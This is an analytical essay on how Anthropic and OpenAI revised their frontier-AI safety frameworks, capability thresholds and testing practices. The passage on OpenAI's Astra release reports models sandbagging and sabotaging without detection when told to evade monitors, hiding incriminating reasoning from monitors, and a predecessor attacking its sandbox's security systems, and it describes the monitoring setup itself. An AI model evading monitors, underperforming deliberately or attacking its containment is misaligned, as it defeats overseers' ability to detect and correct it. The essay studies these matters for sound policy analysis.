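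Anthropic also dealt with three of its four shortfalls by changing the rule to fit what it had done. It lengthened the interval, dropped the sixfold buffer, and stopped specifying its tests in advance. It responded to the fourth, weak testing techniques, by keeping track of such gaps so that it could avoid them. One of the two lessons it drew from the year was that its policy needed more flexibility.

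Some of that flexibility came with a new duty to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, instead of running a fixed list of tests. This could be more demanding, since a fixed list can miss a new danger. It is also harder for outsiders to check than a date.

The change was probably part improvement and part relaxation, since Anthropic learned that rushed tests were poor tests and, of the possible solutions, chose one that reduced its workload. Outsiders can debate this only because the first policy contained a number. If Anthropic had promised only to test "regularly", nobody could have shown that a test was three days late.

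### Reconsidering thresholds after an upgrade

Anthropic's early policy also required the company to plan ahead. By the time it was developing models at one safety level, it had to have defined the tests for the next level up, so it would always know what to look for before it got there.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped this rule because dangerous abilities can develop at different rates. A model might be close to automating AI research but still far from helping a state build new weapons, so "the next level" could mean several things. Anthropic instead committed to reconsidering its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards.

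A developer's upgrade to its protections is a sensible time to revise its framework. Suppose a developer puts strong protections on all its models because they can now help novices make known biological weapons. If its next model can do the same, the developer doesn't need to respond, since the protections are already there. It now needs to know which further ability would make those protections inadequate, and its old list of thresholds may not include that ability. An upgrade is also a large project that the company carries out itself, so nobody can overlook it.

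The new rule requires less than the old one, though. Anthropic previously had to produce a set of tests for the next level, which an outsider could ask to see. Under the new rule it only had to reconsider its thresholds, so if it decided they were fine, it would have nothing to show. The rule also applies only when a developer upgrades its safeguards, so a developer that is slow to upgrade also postpones the review in which it might have found that it needed to move faster.

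Anthropic has since put its ASL-3 protections into force, the sort of upgrade the rule was written for. Its page of updates doesn't describe a resulting review of the thresholds. The company may have held one and kept every threshold, or discussed the thresholds as part of its complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026. In the current policy, the rule appears only in the changelog, as something Anthropic adopted in 2025. The changelog entry for the rewrite doesn't mention dropping the rule, and refers readers to a separate post for a summary of the changes.

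### Astra and the missing standard

OpenAI's 2025 framework describes in some detail what the company must do when a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI has to follow a long list of security practices, including independent audits and strict limits on access, and an appendix gives examples of safeguards and ways of testing them. The only instruction for the Critical level in cybersecurity is that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level.

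OpenAI knew that this part was unfinished and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 critique, also pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

There is a decent case for leaving the standard blank. Protections are hard to design for a model nobody has seen, and a list written too early may be useless when the model arrives. The developer also bears the consequences of delay, because the instruction to halt requires it to stop work if it hasn't written the standard in time. But this only works if the developer takes "halt" literally and actually stops.

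OpenAI had two obvious occasions to fill the gap. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and in April its yearly review was due. Neither led to a new version of its framework. Under a rule like the one Anthropic abandoned, but extended to cover safeguards as well as tests, OpenAI would have needed a Critical standard by February, six months before the question became urgent.

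On August 6, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It also said it would work with government agencies and safety organizations to test the model.

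By August 18, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but OpenAI said a significant amount of work was still paused. OpenAI had also built a more thorough monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the full record of the model's actions. When they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

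On August 28, with the new requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused. It had strong evidence when it confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI found that Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws along the way. In expert-led tests, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web file.

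OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first announcement.

### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

OpenAI can argue that it complied with its framework. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and until September 1 the company had said only that Astra might have reached it. By then OpenAI had written stricter requirements for isolating, monitoring and training such models. If those requirements count as the missing standard, the duty to halt never took effect. The framework does not require OpenAI to include the standard in its text. A complete halt could also have interrupted safety research on Astra, which OpenAI was moving to its more secure systems first.

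This is a fair reading of the words, but it takes away much of the point of having a standard. When a developer writes a standard in advance, it decides how good its safeguards have to be before it knows how good they are. OpenAI worked out its requirements while preparing Astra for release, and then judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

In OpenAI's published tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. Astra's refusal rate may be enough, since OpenAI has other layers of protection behind the model's refusals, but the framework gives no figure to compare it with.

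In another test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests in which it had been told to develop attacks, and Astra never did. The evidence on monitoring is more worrying. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the release that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught.

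OpenAI answered that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. Both points are reasonable, but OpenAI was relying more heavily on monitoring just as its models were becoming harder to monitor. A Critical standard written beforehand could have set a limit on how much of this was acceptable. Without one, OpenAI had to decide when the product was already finished and ready to release.

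To its credit, OpenAI delayed an important model, used a lot of computing power on monitoring, and published results that made it look bad. A company that wanted to avoid its framework could have declared that Astra was only High. The people running OpenAI in August 2026 seem to have taken the danger seriously. But too much depended on them, because the framework contained only one instruction for them and they chose to follow part of it.

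### What the UK government measured

An outside measurement came three months after the release from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Experts had reviewed the network's security, and the institute had not deliberately added any vulnerabilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute's December 1 account, reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

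GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the models a head start, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, progress was fast. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

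The result is consistent with OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical. It can't show whether Astra was safe to release, because the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The missing standard was supposed to cover those safeguards.

### Still the 2025 text

OpenAI still describes its new practices, but in separate posts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and that it was working on a framework to codify this. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains and monitors models from training to release.

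By December 5, 120 days after the first announcement about Astra, the framework's entry for Critical cyber capability still contained only the instruction to halt, although a Critical model had been on sale since September. The posts describe what OpenAI does much better than the framework does, but they are weaker as commitments. OpenAI has to put proposed changes to the framework to its Safety Advisory Group, but the framework doesn't require that review when the company drops a practice described only in a post.

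## What evidence should move a threshold

When a trigger prompts a developer to review its framework, the developer should decide what to do based on evidence, and the kind of evidence it needs depends on the decision. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, it needs evidence about the model, such as test scores, experts' ratings, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. To judge whether the threshold is in the right place, it needs evidence about the world, such as what has so far kept people from making biological weapons. To judge whether it can drop a safeguard, it needs to know how many dangerous and how many harmless requests the safeguard stops, and whether another safeguard would catch the dangerous ones.

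People can easily mistake evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold for evidence about where the threshold should be. Suppose experts find that a model is a good laboratory assistant but no substitute for a leading virologist. If the threshold requires such a substitute, the model is below it. But the finding is no reason to set the threshold there, because the experts assessed the model, not how much help a weapons team would need.

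Before evidence about a safeguard can be used, someone has to check that the safeguard was on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Even if those conversations caused no harm, that would be little evidence that the filters are unnecessary, because contractors are not the people the filters are meant to stop.

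### The cost of each mistake

A developer that is unsure about a danger can make two mistakes. It can relax a protection that was needed, at a cost M, or keep one that was not needed, at a cost F. Call the probability that the danger is real p. Keeping the protection is a mistake only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Relaxing it is a mistake only if there is, so its expected cost is p × M. The developer should keep the protection as long as p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

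p > F / (F + M)

If wrongly keeping the protection and wrongly relaxing it are equally bad, the developer should keep it when danger is more likely than not. If wrongly relaxing it is 99 times as bad (M = 99 and F = 1), the developer should keep it whenever the probability of danger is above 1 percent. At 5 percent, keeping it has an expected loss of 0.95 and relaxing it has an expected loss of 4.95. At half a percent, the expected losses are about 1 and 0.5, so the developer should relax the protection.

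When going without a needed protection is this much worse than keeping an unneeded one, a 1 percent suspicion justifies adding a protection, but removing one requires 99 percent confidence that it is unnecessary. Even a perfectly honest developer would therefore need stronger proof for loosening than for tightening. The WHO panel followed similar logic when it accepted laboratory tests as enough to stop recommending an antibody but not enough to start recommending one.

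Nobody knows the values of M and F, and F can be large. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with nearly all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that this was because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. The blocks also kept many students, doctors and biologists from using the model for biology. In August the company cut blocks by about 85 percent but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

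Making a filter more precise in this way also lowers the probability of danger at which it is worth keeping. If F falls from 1 to 0.15 and the filter still catches the dangerous requests, it is worth keeping as long as that probability is at least about 0.15 percent. So a developer that finds a protection too burdensome should first try to make it more precise.

The developer's self-interest is a separate problem. An AI company bears most of the cost of needless caution, through lost sales and annoyed customers, but most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people. Suppose the company would bear only 4 of the 99 units of harm. From its own point of view, it should keep the protection only if the probability of danger is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the real probability is 10 percent, the company would see the protection as a waste of money even though it is well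 worth keeping for society.

Many employees plainly care about the other 95 units too. But requiring 99 percent confidence doesn't help much if the party that wants to relax the rule also calculates the percentage. When wrongly relaxing a rule would do more harm than wrongly keeping it, there is reason to ask for more evidence and, because that party has a stake in the result, to have somebody else examine it.

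### Testing again and again

Testing data repeatedly as they accumulate makes false findings more likely. If researchers test a useless drug once, at the usual 5 percent level, they have a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding that it works. If they repeat the test as more patients finish the trial, and stop as soon as the drug seems to work, the chance rises to about 8 percent with two tests, 14 percent with five, and 25 percent with twenty, according to *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969). Five separate trials would have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false finding (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance is lower for five tests in one trial because each test reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

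Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five planned looks, researchers can bring the overall error rate back to 5 percent by using a significance level of about 1.6 percent each time. Alternatively, they can be extremely strict at the early looks, when there are few data, and use a level of about 4 percent at the last one.

Living reviews have the same difficulty, except that nobody knows how many trials will eventually appear. In one method, trial sequential analysis, the team first calculates how much data a reliable answer would need. It then applies a very strict standard while the data fall well short of that amount, and relaxes the standard as the data approach it. Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues compared four such methods for living reviews in 2017. They thought that an ordinary meta-analysis could be enough for a review that only reports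 the current evidence, but that reviews used for decisions called for more caution.

AI developers also test successive versions of a model repeatedly, with tests that change over time. Repeated testing is dangerous if one reassuring score is enough to release the model. If one alarming score is enough to bring in protections, repeated testing produces more false alarms, which is tolerable when M = 99 and F = 1.

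Suppose a test clears 95 percent of safe models and 5 percent of dangerous ones, and a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If the model passes on its only attempt, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 0.6 percent, low enough to relax protections. But suppose the developer runs ten independent versions of the test and reports only the best result. A dangerous model will pass at least once about 40 percent of the time, so a pass lowers the probability of danger only to about 4 percent. In that case the protections should stay, even though the report looks the same.

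Developers should decide beforehand which model version and which test will count, and publish every attempt. For dangerous abilities, the highest score usually matters most, because an attacker who fails can try again. Anthropic does some of this by testing several versions of a model during training and considering the trend as well as the final version. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 takes several biology scores from an earlier version without safety training, because the finished model sometimes refused the tasks, which would have made it seem less capable than it was.

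Changing a test can affect the results as much as repeating it. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work that include images. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic published both sets of scores and doesn't consider the differences meaningful. A developer that published only the version it preferred could have chosen which model ranked higher.

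In medicine, a drug stays the same while data about it accumulate, but each new AI model is different from the last and usually more capable. A finding that last year's model was safe therefore loses value with every release, however carefully the developer reached it, and no statistical correction can fix this.

### From fixed tests to a general argument

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed tests and sixfold buffer with a commitment to make an "affirmative case" that each model is sufficiently far from the thresholds. It also dropped a rule that testers should use 1 percent of the model's computing power to draw out its abilities. Testers instead have to match the effort that real attackers would likely make, and estimate informally how further training and research would change the results.

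Fixed tests can miss new dangers, and Anthropic pointed out that they can also raise an alarm well below the level that matters. The company also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic had been relying on rough predictions instead of a measured buffer. It considered them good enough while abilities were improving smoothly, but thought measurements might become necessary later.

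Later experience supports the complaint about fixed tests. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models must design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten viruses. But the automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that would not, and Anthropic plans to retire the test. If a framework had made this test its official measure of danger, the developer would have had to keep using it or amend the framework.

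A general argument can also use evidence that no test captures, and the long documents that go with it can be revealing. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having doubted the value of the company's regular risk reports, but finds that they disclose a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

A developer can construct a general argument after it has seen the results. If a model plans badly, the developer can argue that planning is the essential skill. If the next model plans well but has few original ideas, it can argue that originality is essential instead. Each argument may be sincere, and even correct, but a developer that keeps making such arguments would never have to admit that a model had crossed the threshold.

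A fixed buffer had the opposite weakness, because it set a precise number for something that nobody could measure. Without a sound method behind it, such a number may only encourage people to find a calculation that gives the answer they want. Anthropic was right to stop pretending that it could verify a factor of six. But it could still have stated before each round of tests what result would defeat its argument, such as two out of ten experts giving the model the top rating. It could do this and still replace the tests every few months.

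### When nobody can rule the danger out

Ruling out a capability means showing that a model is below the threshold, which is much harder than failing to show that it is above. Anthropic no longer tries very hard to rule out dangerous capabilities involving known biological weapons. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model provided the relevant level of help, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic has since "conservatively treated" its more capable models the same way.

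This is what the decision rule recommends when p is clearly above 1 percent and nobody can say whether it is 10 or 60 percent. The test results also support this. On two long tasks that simulate acquiring a dangerous virus, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. On the virology questions it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold for known weapons, which it now calls CB-1. Because the protections are in place either way, Anthropic gains little from determining whether the model crosses it.

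*Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no verdicts about thresholds and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic had already reported trouble ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

### A trial with 153 novices

Written tests can't show whether a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this directly. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

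Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

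This is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in one summer. The finding is useful because these models already scored well on written biology tests.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no dangerous help. So few people finished the core tasks that even a doubling, from five successes to ten, would not have been statistically significant. Suppose a developer thought before the trial that AI had a 20 percent chance of doubling a novice's odds and an 80 percent chance of making no difference. The actual counts, four and five, are about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds, so the probability of a doubling falls from 20 percent to about 9 percent. With M = 99 and F = 1, that drop is nowhere near enough to justify removing a safeguard.

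The result is also hard to apply to later models. Claude Mythos 5.1 and its successors are more capable than anything the participants used, and they can carry out long tasks by themselves, while 2025 chatbots mostly answered questions. The participants were novices, whereas Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with something like a science degree, who might make better use of the same advice. A lack of laboratory skills held people back in 2025 and presumably still does, which gives some reason to think that exam scores still overstate the danger. Finding out by how much would take a new trial with current models, and those models would also be old by the time the results were ready.

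### The new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has considerably reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, now called CB-2, since introducing the closest predecessor in 2025. The April 2026 wording comes from *CB Threat Models*, another part of the online summary of the Mythos Preview card.

| Date | Whom the model would help | How much it would have to help |
|---|---|---|
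| March 2025 | "moderately resourced state programs" | "substantially uplift" their ability to develop weapons |
| April 2026 | Threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "significantly help" them |
| May 2026 | A "well-resourced team" | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |

Under the current text, the team might have millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs from top universities, and the weapon would have to be able to cause a disaster at least comparable to COVID-19.

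Anthropic explained that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". This has some merit, because the old wording was vague enough to cover models that hardly changed the danger. Almost any good research tool gives "significant" help to a team of scientists, if only by saving them weeks of reading. The new wording at least specifies a particular obstacle that a model must remove to meet the threshold.

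But the change also made the threshold harder to reach. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that no other kind of help now counts, and that Anthropic presumes a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters. A model might save a weapons team a year of failed experiments without matching a world-leading expert. A team that already has its expert might mainly need help with production. Both kinds of help could have counted under the April wording.

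Evidence about past weapons programs could partly settle whether the new threshold is in the right place. The threshold would be sensible if well-funded teams had repeatedly failed for lack of one brilliant designer, but not if they had failed because of contaminated equipment, poor management or trouble spreading the agent. The policy describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" but gives no evidence for that, and its changelog covers the revision in half a sentence.

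The documents also describe the change differently. The changelog records that Anthropic "revises" the threshold, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" among the changes to the policy. But Mowshowitz and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an online tracker of company policies, both point out that the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 called it a clarification. That label seems wrong, because "significantly help" and "functionally substitute" are different amounts of help, and a model could easily do the first without the second.

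Claude Mythos 5 seems to have been such a model. Anthropic judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to what the April wording described, although Anthropic did not specify novel weapons. If Anthropic had published its verdict on Mythos 5 under both wordings, readers would have known whether the revision changed the answer.

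In practice the revision may have reduced protection only a little. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing safeguards to a wider range of biology, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share them with policymakers. It had already extended the safeguards for Mythos 5 and kept them for later models. The larger difference is in what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry at that level, which probably includes protecting model weights against very capable state hackers. Anthropic aims for that standard but does not promise to meet it alone.

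### The verdicts on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has since judged three more models to be below CB-2. For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, it relied heavily on experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They then rated how much the model had added, from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert). No expert gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it 0.

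The experts said the assistant was excellent at reviewing research and organizing logistics but poor at judgment. It made tenfold scaling errors, guessed at doses, kept returning to the same design, and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who already knew the subject tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. This is a strong argument that the model could not replace a specialist, because a team without one would not notice when it was wrong.

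The small number of experts is a weakness. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that there may have been fewer than ten, with only three for chemistry. If three experts chosen at random all withhold the top rating, more than half of all such experts could still be willing to give it. With nine, the share could still be over a quarter. So although the ratings don't show that Mythos 5.1 is at the level of a world-leading expert, they are too few to rule it out.

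Another exercise supported the opposite conclusion. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to devise a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were not. The experts did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best non-expert beat one expert on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that the non-experts had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

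That is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes. There are good reasons not to treat it as crossing the threshold. Only five teams took part, the task was defensive, the experts were not necessarily among the few hundred best in the world, and a plan on paper is far from a working weapon. But the exercise and the experts' ratings conflict on the central question of whether the model can substitute for missing expertise, and Anthropic had to weigh one against the other. It acknowledged "some uncertainty" about the result and kept the wider safeguards.

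Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a shorter argument for the same conclusion. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again judged the model below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. He also doubted that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in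 ability before it happened.

A gradual rise could also go unnoticed. Mythos 5.1 was modestly better than Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 was modestly different from Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 was another modest improvement. If each step adds 10 percent to a model's usefulness, five steps add 61 percent, but no single comparison with the previous model will look alarming. Anthropic called the verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones, so that model may already have been close to the threshold. Anthropic could guard against missing a gradual rise by comparing every new model with a fixed point, such as a feasibility score of 6 out of 10, and announcing that score before the next round of tests.

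## How Anthropic redrew its threshold for automated AI research

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of AI progress to double. The worry is that if AI speeds up its own development, new abilities could arrive faster than people can test for them or build safeguards. Anthropic has reworded the threshold five times since 2023, and in November 2026 it told investors it had met the latest version.

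| Version | Central wording | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation | First version | |
| October 2024 | "significantly advance AI development" | AI progress could outpace testing | A new threshold, while the one for replication lost most of its force |
| March 2025 | "fully automate entry-level AI research work", and separately "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Little change |
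| February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Part of a complete rewrite | Harder to cross |
| April 2026 | Doubled progress in "aggregate AI capabilities" | Some readers could take the old words to mean researchers' productivity | Harder than on that reading |
| July 2026 | "observe or expect double the rate of progress", with further acceleration likely | People asked whether a constant pace could count | Harder than if it could |

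### From replication to research

Autonomous replication and adaptation is roughly a model's ability to survive and spread without human help, for example by earning money and renting computers to run more copies of itself. Under the 2023 policy, a model with this ability would have needed stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reaches it, Anthropic tests the model further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but does not have to apply them yet.

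Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities did not call for ASL-3 protections at the level it first considered. It disclosed this loosening as a change of mind. *My reading of Anthropic's ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted*, a forum comment from before the revision, complained that Anthropic was already treating the threshold as a mere "yellow line". The comment granted that the threshold might be too low, but argued that in that case Anthropic should "raise it officially", which it more or less did.

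The same revision added the threshold for AI research. A model that excels at AI research can be dangerous without leaving the company's computers, because it helps produce successors that nobody is ready for. Anthropic also saw this ability as an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, when it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It would reach the higher level when it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. A model could reach the lower level without reaching the higher one, because a company could automate everything its newest recruits do and still progress at its usual pace if it were limited by senior researchers' time or computing power.

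Once a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that named the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

### Two weeks in February

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

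One of those judgments came from a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

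METR's more basic criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. If AI doubled the output of each person on a 100-person team, it would not have replaced anyone, but the team's work could still become dangerous sooner.

On February 24, two weeks after admitting the difficulty, Anthropic published its rewritten policy, which dropped the entry-level threshold. AI would meet the remaining threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which is much harder than doing a junior researcher's job.

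Anthropic gained less from this than it may seem. It was already writing the sabotage reports that the lower level would have required, and in the new policy it promised regular Risk Reports regardless of which thresholds its models had crossed. A threshold that nobody can assess objectively is also a poor trigger. However, Anthropic could have replaced it with one easier to measure. It acknowledges in its current policy that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements may be sensible, but it has not added any.

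### The arithmetic of a doubled rate

The phrase about compressing two years into one could mean that AI doubles the rate at which models improve, or that it doubles the productivity of the researchers who improve them. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic specified in April that it meant the rate of improvement.

In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective, so effective scaling increases 9×. Two normal years give an increase of 9 × 9 = 81×. To double the rate of progress, a developer has to achieve that 81× increase in one year. An 18× increase would be twice as large as 9×, but only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

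AI that automates research mainly improves algorithms. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reached a similar figure of 2.5 to 3 times the usual pace.

Researchers would have to become faster still, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model Cotra uses, labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of researchers' productivity. To triple that pace, researchers would have to become nine times as productive. The table applies this model to Anthropic's example.

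| Researchers' productivity | Yearly gain from algorithms | Total effective scaling | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 9× | Normal |
| 2× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 times normal |
| 4× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 times normal |
| 9× | 27× | 81× | 2 times normal |

The true relationship may be quite different, because nobody knows how much labor and computing power each contribute. Cotra also expects the requirement to rise over time, since faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She guesses that Anthropic's researchers would now have to be about ten times as productive to sustain a doubled rate.

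The choice between the two meanings mattered a great deal in April 2026. Around then, Anthropic was taking seriously a report that Claude Mythos Preview had made its technical staff four times as productive. That would have been double what a productivity threshold required. Under the meaning Anthropic chose, a fourfold productivity gain comes to about 1.5 times the normal rate in the simple model.

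The fourfold figure was doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took it to mean that AI help was worth as much as every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, and considered this very unlikely. Output measures can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

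Anthropic had good reason to choose the rate of progress, which is closer to the danger and harder for staff enthusiasm to inflate. "Two years of AI progress" also sounds more like progress than productivity, so Anthropic probably meant this all along. But it was inconsistent about how much it had changed. On its updates page it wrote that the edit did not significantly alter the substance, while in its changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to match the original intent.

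### Why a constant pace does not count

Since July 2026, a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. It can be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress can accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects at least double the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI.
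- The rate is also at least double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research is a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The second condition settled a question that had come up in discussions of the policy. Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress from slowing. Suppose discoveries are getting harder to make, and the yearly gain would have fallen from 9× to 3× without AI, but with AI it stays at 9×. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, because a 9× gain equals two successive 3× gains, but the observed pace is unchanged.

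Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI even faster. If research keeps getting harder in a way that cancels out the increasing help from AI, progress may continue at a steady pace, and people would have about as much time to prepare for each new model as they do now. The observed rate of progress is also easier to measure than the rate in a world without AI, which nobody can observe.

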